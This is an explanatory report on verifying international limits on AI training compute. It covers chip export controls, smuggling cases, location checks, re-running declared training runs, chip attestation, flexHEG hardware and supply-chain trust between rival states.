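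Under one exemption to the remote-access provision, a data centre doesn't need a licence if the customer uses the chips exclusively for a commercial recommender system, the kind of software that suggests products or videos. The company relying on the exemption has to file a notice with BIS. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 5,000 chips in Thailand for recommendations but also uses them at night to train a language model. Checking the chips' location and the customer's name wouldn't reveal the training, so BIS would need job logs or some technical check of the chips' work.

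The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports each month on the products, quantities, destinations and parties. Those reports could help a verifier build a ledger of chips. Host governments may add their own records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

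Lawyers disagree about whether BIS has the authority for all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had itself campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December. Nvidia has said it will follow the rule and has asked Congress to give the rule a clear legal basis. A foreign data centre operator facing large losses might prefer to challenge the rule in court.

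### What the smuggling cases reveal

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. A November 2025 indictment alleged a smaller scheme that ran through Thailand and Malaysia. Asianet Newsable reported both cases based on a statement by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which supports tighter controls. The committee also concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to build its model.

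These are accusations, but they give an idea of the scale. Assuming roughly that a chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server, $2 billion buys 50,000 chips. A developer with all of them in a single cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At the same price, eight times $100 million buys 20,000 chips, which could complete the same run more slowly.

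We can't estimate from such cases how much BIS misses, because prosecutors can charge only the schemes they find, and a single large seizure might mean that enforcement is working or that the trade is enormous. But the alleged routes through third countries do show a weakness in checking buyers only at the time of sale. Chips can leave the United States with their paperwork in order and be diverted later. Avellar makes the same point about customer screening in general, which can help stop a bad sale but can't monitor what happens afterwards.

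Regular delay checks would probably have exposed some of these schemes sooner. A chip in China would have taken too long to reply, and one that never replied would have stood out once neighbouring chips were online. Investigators would still have had to find the chip. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence only observes and has no kill switch, so the company could not disable a smuggled chip even if it learned where the chip was.

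### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced chips and would oblige chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. In early December it had still not become law, but The Standard reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

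The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a whistleblower whose original information led to a successful case could receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected. The bill would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and bar employers from punishing staff for making one.

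The bill would give investigators a source inside the companies that move the chips, such as a warehouse manager who notices that a delivery left again the same night. Location software can't locate chips that nobody has switched on. But the reward comes from fines, so it depends on the offender having money that an American court can reach. This gives an employee of a reseller with assets in the United States a strong reason to come forward, while an employee of a shell company in Shenzhen has very little reason to and faces much greater danger.

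### Objections to tracking chips

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers could route location signals through other computers or switch them off. This is a serious problem for systems that rely on internet addresses or satellite positioning, but much less so for those that use signed and timed replies. Rerouting a reply can only add delay, and the agency can follow up if a chip is switched off and stops replying. Other ways to cheat, such as stealing a key from the hardware or taking over a trusted server, are harder. It is uncertain how hard they are in practice, because nobody has published a test of such a system against a well-funded state.

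Hoefer also warns that tracking features would create new targets for hackers and could broadcast sensitive locations. Nvidia responds that its agent is open source, can only read data and cannot control the chip. That addresses the fear of a remote off-switch, but a central record of where thousands of chips are and how heavily they are used would still interest any intelligence service. A pure delay check collects less data, since it gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server, but the results would still need protection.

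The chip industry complains mainly about cost and readiness. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes a blanket mandate for on-chip mechanisms that it calls untested and potentially infeasible. Avellar expects delay checks to be relatively cheap because newer chips can already sign messages. Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software runs on more than 100,000 chips, which shows that it works at that scale but not that it works against deliberate deception. The industry's warning about untested security therefore still has some merit, even though its members also have sales to protect.

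Another objection is that honest companies would bear the burden while smugglers carried on. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. He was still willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. The burden could be worthwhile because inspectors have fewer places to search when honest companies can prove where their chips are. This benefit depends on nearly everyone taking part, and on BIS having the staff to visit those who don't.

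Hoefer's strongest argument is that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might be part of a cluster that an intermediary runs for a Chinese one, and better tracking can't tell which. Hoefer would rather have the government examine customers, resellers and cloud services, and the November rule does some of this. But even a perfectly accurate customer list would not show how much compute a permitted customer had used on a model.

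A treaty also requires a stricter standard than export control does. Avellar argues that a check can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, because it makes smuggling more expensive. That is reasonable when the aim is to slow a rival down. But about 20,000 chips are enough to violate a compute limit, and a system that tracked 99.9% of the world's chips could still miss that many, even though it would be a great success for export enforcement.

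### Why the checked party agrees

Owners of foreign data centres let American inspectors in because they want American chips. Under the November rule, a data centre that keeps serving restricted customers without a licence may face limits on future supplies. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Nvidia has similar power over its customers, since a neocloud that can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon lose business to one that can.

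This power is weakest against the country the controls are mainly aimed at. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some exports to China if, among other conditions, the buyer screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Such conditions bind only companies that buy the chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese cluster built from Chinese chips would not be subject to BIS's conditions and would have no Nvidia software on it.

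Export controls also produce no evidence about clusters inside the United States, which China would want to check just as closely. Under a treaty between equals, the United States would have to accept trusted servers, inspected by China, that time how quickly chips in American data centres reply. It would also have to let Chinese officials compare serial numbers there. The United States has never had to offer such access in order to send its own inspectors into Malaysia.

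## Checking a declared training run by repeating part of it

Export inspectors can establish where a chip is and who rents it, but checking a compute limit requires knowing what the chip calculated. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard University, published the first full protocol for finding this out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model. Under the protocol, chips save small pieces of evidence as they work, operators keep records that explain the evidence, and a verifier checks a random sample of both.

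Suppose an operator with 20,000 H100s declares that it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 130 days at 40% of peak speed. The operator actually trained on 25 trillion tokens over 217 days, using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and breaking a limit of 10^26. This is the false declaration from the European example at ten times the scale, and comparing documents would again be unlikely to expose it.

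### Fingerprints and transcripts

At random moments, software built into each chip hashes the model weights in the chip's memory and stores this hash, the fingerprint, with the date. A large model is spread over many chips, so each fingerprint covers only part of it.

Chips don't need to take fingerprints often. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s at 40% of peak, whether 20,000 chips work for 145 days or 1.4 million work for two. If each chip takes one fingerprint every ten days on average, the run leaves about 290,000 fingerprints. An inspector who visits once a month could miss a two-day run, but its fingerprints would still be there at the next visit.

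The operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order the run used them, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can restart after a crash. The operator should commit to the transcript by giving the verifier a hash of it before the inspectors pick any chips.

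The inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the operator to match each one to a point in a transcript. The verifier confirms that the hash of the weights at that point matches the fingerprint. It also repeats the training that led to some of these points, in a facility that both sides trust, to check whether the declared data and code produce those weights.

A fingerprint that matches no transcript means the chip did something undeclared. In the example, the operator declared 130 days of training, so it has 87 days of fingerprints to explain. The operator would have to invent another job for those days, with a transcript that gives the right results when the verifier repeats it.

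| Party | What it must hold | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Dated fingerprints | Until an inspector has read them |
| Operator | Data in order, code, settings, random seeds, checkpoints | Until inspection of the chips that did the work |
| Verifier | List of all chips and owners, hashes of transcripts | As long as the agreement lasts |
| Re-run facility | Copies of the parts under test | During the test |

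With random selection, a chip could go for years without an inspection, so the parties would probably have to agree on a date after which the operator may delete its records. Of these records, the checkpoints take up the most space. To resume training exactly, the operator has to save both the weights and the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the training program uses to calculate the next change to each parameter. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent protocol for repeating parts of a training run, includes the optimiser state in what the operator must commit to in advance. With a common optimiser, weights and state together take about 12 bytes per parameter, so each checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model is about 12 terabytes, and 1,000 of them take up 12 petabytes. The cost of storing them is small compared with that of 20,000 chips.

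### How many chips to inspect

If a share p of the chips took part in a violation and inspectors check k chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the guilty chips is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so all k checks miss with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 1% and k is 300, that probability is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. In a country with two million AI chips, the operator's 20,000 chips are 1% of the total, so inspectors would need to check only 300 chips to have that 95% chance.

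Shavit's calculations use a 90% chance of detection and a period of 30 days, which takes about 230 checks at p = 1%. The run in the example lasts seven months, so inspectors with a smaller budget could spread the checks out. If they check 100 chips a month, they have a 63% chance of catching the violation in any one month, and about a 98% chance of catching it within four months.

The formula also works for other kinds of evidence, such as records of data-centre traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of these records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much traffic there is.

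The number of checks depends on the share of chips used in the violating run. A run of a given size takes up a smaller share as the total number of chips grows, so inspectors need more checks to catch it. If the country had 20 million chips, the same 20,000 would be 0.1% of them, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

One of the calculation's three assumptions is that the choice is random and the operator can't predict or influence it. If inspectors always start with the newest building, the operator can use an older one.

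This calculation also assumes that the operator hasn't tampered with the logs, so every chip involved in the violation has logged a fingerprint that reveals it. If only half of those chips have, 300 checks find the violation 78% of the time, and a 95% chance requires about 600. In an example from *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing companies that serve language models, a company cheats on 10% of requests and each check recognises only 1% of the false answers. An auditor would then need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the company. Because the operator physically controls the chips, each chip would have to sign its log with a key that the operator can't access.

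Finally, the list of chips has to be complete. A smuggled chip that isn't on the list can't be sampled, so the 95% applies only to listed chips.

### What a re-run can prove

The technique of repeating parts of a training run comes from research on a different problem. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to let a model's owner prove that it had done the work of training, for instance after someone stole the model. Training consists of many small steps:

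new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's error on a batch of data would change if each weight changed slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The owner records the starting weights, the batches used and a series of intermediate weights. A verifier can then pick any stretch of the run, retrain on the same batches from the weights recorded at its start, and check whether the result matches the weights recorded at its end. Jia and colleagues argue that a thief who has only the final weights can't work backwards to a convincing history without doing at least as much computation as the original training.

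That protects well against thieves, who want to avoid the cost of training. But a state that breaks a compute limit has already paid for the training and wants to lie about it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter standard, called proof-of-training-data. An operator should be unable to find a false dataset that would lead to the same model, even with plenty of time and compute.

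Part of their solution is to stop the operator from freely choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The operator hashes every item in its dataset, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result. The final hash is the random seed that determines both the starting weights and the order. If the operator later changes one character of the declared data, the seed and the entire order change, and the new order will no longer match the checkpoints.

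The other part relies on the fact that models do unusually well on data they have just seen. If a checkpoint came from the declared segment of data, the model should have memorised that segment better than other text. Choi and colleagues could test this with 1% of the data. They estimate that their new checks, without any re-runs, take 1.3% of the original training compute. For the declared run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, that would occupy about 1,100 H100s for a month.

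They tried the checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. In one simulated attack, they joined the first half of one run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. When they filled such a gap with artificial checkpoints, the memorisation test detected those too.

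Hidden extra data were harder to find. Choi and colleagues secretly added either 50% more text or 5% of a different kind of data (computer code) to a single segment. The memorisation test detected neither addition, because a verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. But the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount during that segment, and repeating it with the declared data produced different weights.

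This suggests the method could catch the operator with 10 trillion undeclared tokens. If the operator spread them evenly through the run, almost any segment would fail when repeated. If it trained on them first and declared the resulting weights as its random starting point, those weights would not match the seed. The method is weaker against small additions in a few segments, which Choi and colleagues say it can't reliably detect. Such additions matter more for a ban on particular data than for a compute limit, unless the declared run is already very close to the limit.

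However, the GPT-2 run took only about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly 15 million times less than the limit in the example. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation gets stronger in larger models but seems to weaken towards the end of training. They don't claim that their checks are provably secure, and they suggest that an operator might hide a large change in the weights by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports.

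Re-runs are also much more expensive than chip inspections. If the operator divides its run into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 300 of them, the audit uses 30% as much compute as the original training. With 100,000 segments, 300 re-runs would use only 0.3%, but the operator would have to store 1.2 exabytes of checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the operator repeats a chosen segment on its own cluster and saves more closely spaced checkpoints. The verifier then picks a piece of that segment, and the process continues until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to repeat.

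### Why honest re-runs can disagree

Two honest parties can run the same job and get slightly different numbers, because computers round after each operation and the order of the operations affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and how many chips share the work. In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow.

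Jia and colleagues deal with this by accepting a re-run that comes close enough. Choi and colleagues measure closeness like this:

error = distance between the two end points ÷ average distance from the starting checkpoint

If the original and the re-run each moved the weights by 10 units and ended up 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The verifier has to decide how much error to accept. If it accepts too little, it will accuse honest operators, and if it accepts too much, cheats can construct false checkpoints that pass. Later research found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning scheme.

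Tolerance is an even bigger problem for fingerprints. A chip will rarely take a fingerprint exactly at a checkpoint, so the verifier would normally have to recompute the weights at that moment from the previous checkpoint. The hash matches only if every bit is right, so if the training can't be re-run exactly, the operator would have to save the relevant slice of the weights every time a chip took a fingerprint.

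Researchers have made a lot of progress on exact re-runs in the past year. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose training anyone can repeat bit for bit on ordinary processors, Apple chips or Nvidia GPUs. Its developers released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The main drawback was that its matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training, ran several times slower than in a standard setup. A developer that needs 145 days for a run would be very reluctant to accept that slowdown.

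*CertiSum* (2026) reduces this slowdown for training in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per number. It identifies the sums that give identical results in any order, and uses special routines for the rest. The training results are the same on AMD and Nvidia chips, and they stay the same when the operator divides the work among the chips differently. Training with this method was often still faster than training in BF16, a common 16-bit format. That comparison is a little generous, because an operator that already trains in four bits would want to know how much speed it loses compared with ordinary four-bit training.

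The verifier and the operator may not have the same chips, so exact results need to carry over between manufacturers. Choi and colleagues list the need for suitable hardware as one of the main costs of their protocol. An American verifier would have trouble repeating a run from a cluster of Chinese chips, and so far *CertiSum* has shown matching results only for AMD and Nvidia chips.

Inference may be easier to re-run exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that outputs from Nvidia chips can be reproduced bit for bit without slowing the chips down, if the software avoids operations whose order isn't fixed. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights and how it divided the model among the chips. A verifier without the same chips could imitate their rounding in software. This is slow, but practical if the verifier checks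 only a small random sample.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead presents a method for making different chips give the same answer. The method produced identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips in every test of a model's linear layers, which do most of the multiplication. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) accept some noise but limit how far a dishonest operator can exploit it. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so they give the operator and the verifier the same random seed. An honest operator's tokens should then nearly always match those of the verifier's trusted copy, and the operator does no extra computation.

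### Reinforcement learning and inference

Shavit wrote the protocol when pre-training, the initial training on a huge collection of text, took up most of the compute used to develop a language model. Developers now also use a large share of their compute for reinforcement learning and inference. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

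A limit on pre-training alone therefore covers less than it used to. Fine-tuning already left a gap, and a long phase of reinforcement learning widens it. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that agreements might have to focus on inference or on training after the initial run.

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to inference. If a model generates 100 attempts of equal length and is trained on the best 10, generating the attempts takes 200 units of compute (two operations per parameter for each token) and the training takes 60 (six per parameter for each token). A verifier who looks only at the data that changed the weights would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

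The 2023 methods don't fit this kind of training well. Shavit lists online reinforcement learning as an open problem. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it, because the seed depends on the full dataset and the model generates its data during training. They offer a version for data that arrive in large batches, where the operator makes a new seed from each batch before training on it. Something similar might work for batches of attempts, but the operator would still have more freedom to shape the data than in pre-training.

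To make reinforcement learning repeatable, the operator would have to log the tasks, the scoring code, the random seeds and every attempt with its score, including discarded attempts. The log would also have to show which version of the weights produced each attempt, because the weights keep changing and several versions may be in use at once. If the model searched the web or ran a program, the log would have to include the results, since the same web page may be different a month later. It would also have to show which attempts went into each update and in what order. The verifier could then repeat some of the attempts and some of the updates separately.

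For ordinary inference, the operator would log the requests, the seeds, the answers and the technical details needed to re-run them exactly. It wouldn't have to store the model's intermediate calculations, which would take up far too much space. But the requests include customers' private conversations, and Cankaya and colleagues note that the operator has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. Many customers would want that data deleted much sooner.

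Even with a complete log, a verifier might still not know what a model's outputs were used for. Suppose an operator has a declared model write millions of worked solutions for a supposed customer that is really the operator's own secret training project. The weights don't change during inference, so every fingerprint matches the declared model, and the verifier gets the same solutions when it repeats the computation. To catch this, the verifier would need to know where the solutions went.

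The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a related trick, in which developers secretly generate attempts for reinforcement learning on chips that are supposed to be doing something else. One of its proposals is to make operators account for more than 95% of their computation, which would leave at most 5% for secret work. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak, 5% is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, which is below the limit in the example. On a site with 1.4 million H100s, it is almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly nine times the limit. An agreement would therefore have to cap unexplained work in FLOP rather than as a percentage, and the largest sites would have to account for well over 99% of what their chips did.

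## Chips that certify their own work

Shavit's protocol depends on chips signing their fingerprints with a key that the operator can't access. Newer AI chips already contain such keys, which their makers use for attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. If a rival government could rely on these statements, it would have to repeat much less of the work itself.

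### How attestation works

Attestation uses digital signatures. Each chip signs messages with a private key, which is a long secret number, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The manufacturer seals the private key into the hardware at the factory and issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the chip starts, it runs a short program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the hardware. This program loads the next layer of software, checks the manufacturer's signature on it and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. That layer checks the one after it, and so on. This procedure is called secure boot. A common way to record what was loaded is to hash each layer before running it and fold the result into a running value:

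new value = hash of (old value joined to the hash of the next layer)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads later can't erase the record of what loaded before it. Changing a single character in any layer changes the final value.

To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a random number, as in the location checks. The chip signs a message containing that number, the chip's identity and the recorded values. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with a list of approved ones. A match proves that the chip loaded the approved software, but that software could still have an undiscovered flaw.

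*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the standard division of roles. The device, called the attester, produces a report, a verifier judges it, and a "relying party" acts on the verdict. Under a treaty, the relying party would be a rival government, which would first have to agree on the list of approved software.

### What Nvidia's report proves

Nvidia built its version, confidential computing, for customers who rent chips and don't want the cloud company to see their data. The work runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how this works on the H100. Nvidia fuses keys onto the chip during manufacture, secure boot checks the firmware (the chip's built-in software), and a protected area on the server's main processor verifies the chip's report.

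A valid report proves that a device with a genuine Nvidia key answered the verifier's request, and that its firmware and settings matched the listed values. It does not show how much compute a job used. Two H100s could send reports that differ only in their serial numbers, even if one has been idle for 145 days while the other has run at 40% of its peak speed and done 5 × 10^21 FLOP, its full share of a 20,000-chip run of 10^26 FLOP.

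The H100 has counters that track operations. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for measuring compute but the weakest against a dishonest operator, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

Software can add a record of the work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe such a system by the company EQTY Lab. At startup, the hardware keys sign a record of the software and a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs could use these signatures to check that a declared training run took place. But the operator could run a second job without this software, which would leave no signatures.

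Scale is another limit. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server in April 2025. A year later, Ansari still called this the main limitation, but relied on a report from 2025. That report also said Nvidia planned to support larger groups of chips.

The opponent in a compute agreement also differs from the one confidential computing protects against. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that when governments monitor chips, the users themselves could be the attackers. An operator that is breaking a treaty owns the building and can work on the machines for months. Researchers with physical access have defeated current protections, and Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists physical attacks among the serious limitations of trusted execution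 environments.

### Designs that certify the work itself

Baker and colleagues propose hardware-backed workload certificates, which would cover the job as well as the device. The chip would log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. The system software would need access to the chip's memory and its kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation, to establish which code ran and where the model and data were, even if the operator had tried to disguise them. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, but think on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margins of error. That would help measure the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches, which an outside auditor can't measure well.

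*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware, called flexHEG, that puts each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor can read what enters and leaves the AI chip, check it against a rule and sign the result.

In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. A single chip in a large training run multiplies matrices, as it would in many other jobs, so the processors have to work together to identify the run. Before the job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then encrypts its chip's output so that only those devices can read it, which keeps undeclared chips from joining.

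Suppose 20,000 such devices each count 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP. They add their counts to get 9 × 10^25 and issue a certificate showing only that the run stayed below 10^26, so the rival never learns the exact figure. If the operator resumes training the same model months later on other chips, the earlier total has to carry over, or two runs of 9 × 10^25 would each pass even though together they exceed 10^26.

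The guarantee processor can be less powerful than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. It could then check units at random.

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on whether the chip has to verify past work or guarantee future work. For past work, the enclosure only has to show marks of tampering that an inspector can find later. Guaranteeing future work takes more, because an operator that no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosure open and use the chip freely. To prevent this, a tamper-response mechanism would use sensors to detect the intrusion, then erase the signing key and permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that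 nobody could trigger it remotely.

The rules could change through software updates signed by several governments, and the chip might stop working without a new update every three months. If five governments hold keys and all must sign, any one of them could shut down every chip by refusing. If only three must sign, it takes three governments to block an update, but three could also impose a new rule on the other two. A version that only verifies, without blocking anything, would not give governments this power and would still be enough to check a compute limit.

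### Readiness and cost

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. These are the ones closest to the designs above, along with physical inspection for comparison:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of sites | Deployable now |
| Attestation built on existing commercial products | Near-term, needs engineering |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
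| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG certificates | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |

Ansari's "research and development" category covers technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but it tests only one of the data sources a guarantee processor might use.

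Most of Ansari's cost and time estimates come from earlier papers. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across an H100. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would use about 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have room for good protection against attacks, so the real share could be higher.

FlexHEG would also have to encrypt traffic between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption.

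They also guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. For a cluster of 20,000 chips at $40,000 each, including servers, that is $8–16 million, $40 million and $160 million respectively. These are the most a device could cost and still be tolerated, and its actual price might be higher.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says attestation and tamper protection have to be designed into a chip before it goes to the factory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to the leading chips, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

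### Who has to be trusted

A chip's report is only as reliable as the organisations behind it. The designer could include a hidden function, the factory could alter the design, and whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys could certify a fake device. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the general point that attestation shifts trust to these parties but doesn't remove the need for it. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* notes that one company sometimes fills several of these roles. Intel, for example, designs its secure processors, manufactures them and runs the service that vouches for them.

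A signed report from an Nvidia chip could satisfy the United States but not China. Nvidia is an American company, and the main factory for its chips is in Taiwan. To check an American cluster, China would have to trust reports signed with keys from a company that must obey American law. The United States might trust those keys when checking a Chinese cluster, but China would have physical access to the chips.

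This distrust became public on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden means of access or control) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control.

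The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter either, because outsiders can't inspect the full design. A treaty would make such disputes more likely, because location checks and remote rule updates alarm a chip's owner for the same reasons they are useful to a verifier.

States can't easily solve this by making all their own chips. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) observe in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* that the cost of advanced factories forces even governments to outsource production, and that a finished chip is too opaque to inspect completely. When the attacker is a state, Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because one change at the factory can affect an entire production run.

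Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed defences from design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and suggest that neutral organisations could do the checking.

### Checking the hardware

One option is to publish the chip's design, so that experts from both countries could look for back doors in the same files. Nvidia is unlikely to do this for a whole AI chip, since the design is its main commercial asset. But a guarantee processor is small enough to design separately, and its design could start from an open-source security processor such as OpenTitan.

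Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory made what the files describe. They could choose finished chips at random, take them apart layer by layer and compare them with the design. As with the fingerprint checks, a random sample of 300 would give a 95% chance of catching an alteration if 1% of the chips had been altered. Destroying 300 complete AI chips at $40,000 each would cost about $12 million, but separate guarantee processors should be much cheaper.

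Sampling works well if an attacker has altered some chips and the inspectors can recognise the change. It helps much less if the approved design contains a back door, because all 300 chips would match the files. The inspectors would have to find the back door by understanding the design. Matching a chip to its design is also difficult, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem.

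X-ray scanning might let inspectors examine chips without destroying them. The forum thread *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* quotes a study in which Puschner and colleagues judge X-ray methods more promising than slowly removing and photographing each layer. If X-ray methods worked well enough, inspectors could install the same chips they had examined.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting a result when two agree. The United States, China and a third country could each supply one. A single compromised processor couldn't then certify a false result, though it might be able to disrupt the chip's work. Each government that monitored production could also publish its own list of the devices' public keys, to reduce the power of the key-holder. A fake device added by one government would be missing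 from the other lists.

None of this prevents an operator from tampering with a good chip after delivery, which is why flexHEG needs the enclosure. Similar enclosures already protect the small processors that banks and other institutions use for cryptography, but AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and their data links have to pass through the wall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

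The cost per chip matters because a large violation needs thousands of chips. Ansari argues that even a state couldn't economically modify thousands of chips one at a time, and that the realistic aim is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. This argument is good against attacks that require laboratory work on every chip, but weaker if the first successful attack reveals a flaw that the operator can exploit cheaply on all the others.

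Technicians could add enclosures to existing equipment. An enclosure around a whole rack or even a building is easier to install because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip. But ideally nobody would open it once it was sealed, which makes repairs difficult. If 1% of chips failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 52% chance of at least one failure in its first year. The operator could include spare chips in the rack, or inspectors could supervise each repair.

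### Existing chips and Chinese chips

Millions of chips already in use lack some or all of these features. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI chips with the H100, so the older A100 doesn't have it. About 63,000 A100s have the same combined peak speed as 20,000 H100s, so an agreement would have to account for A100s even though developers prefer newer models.

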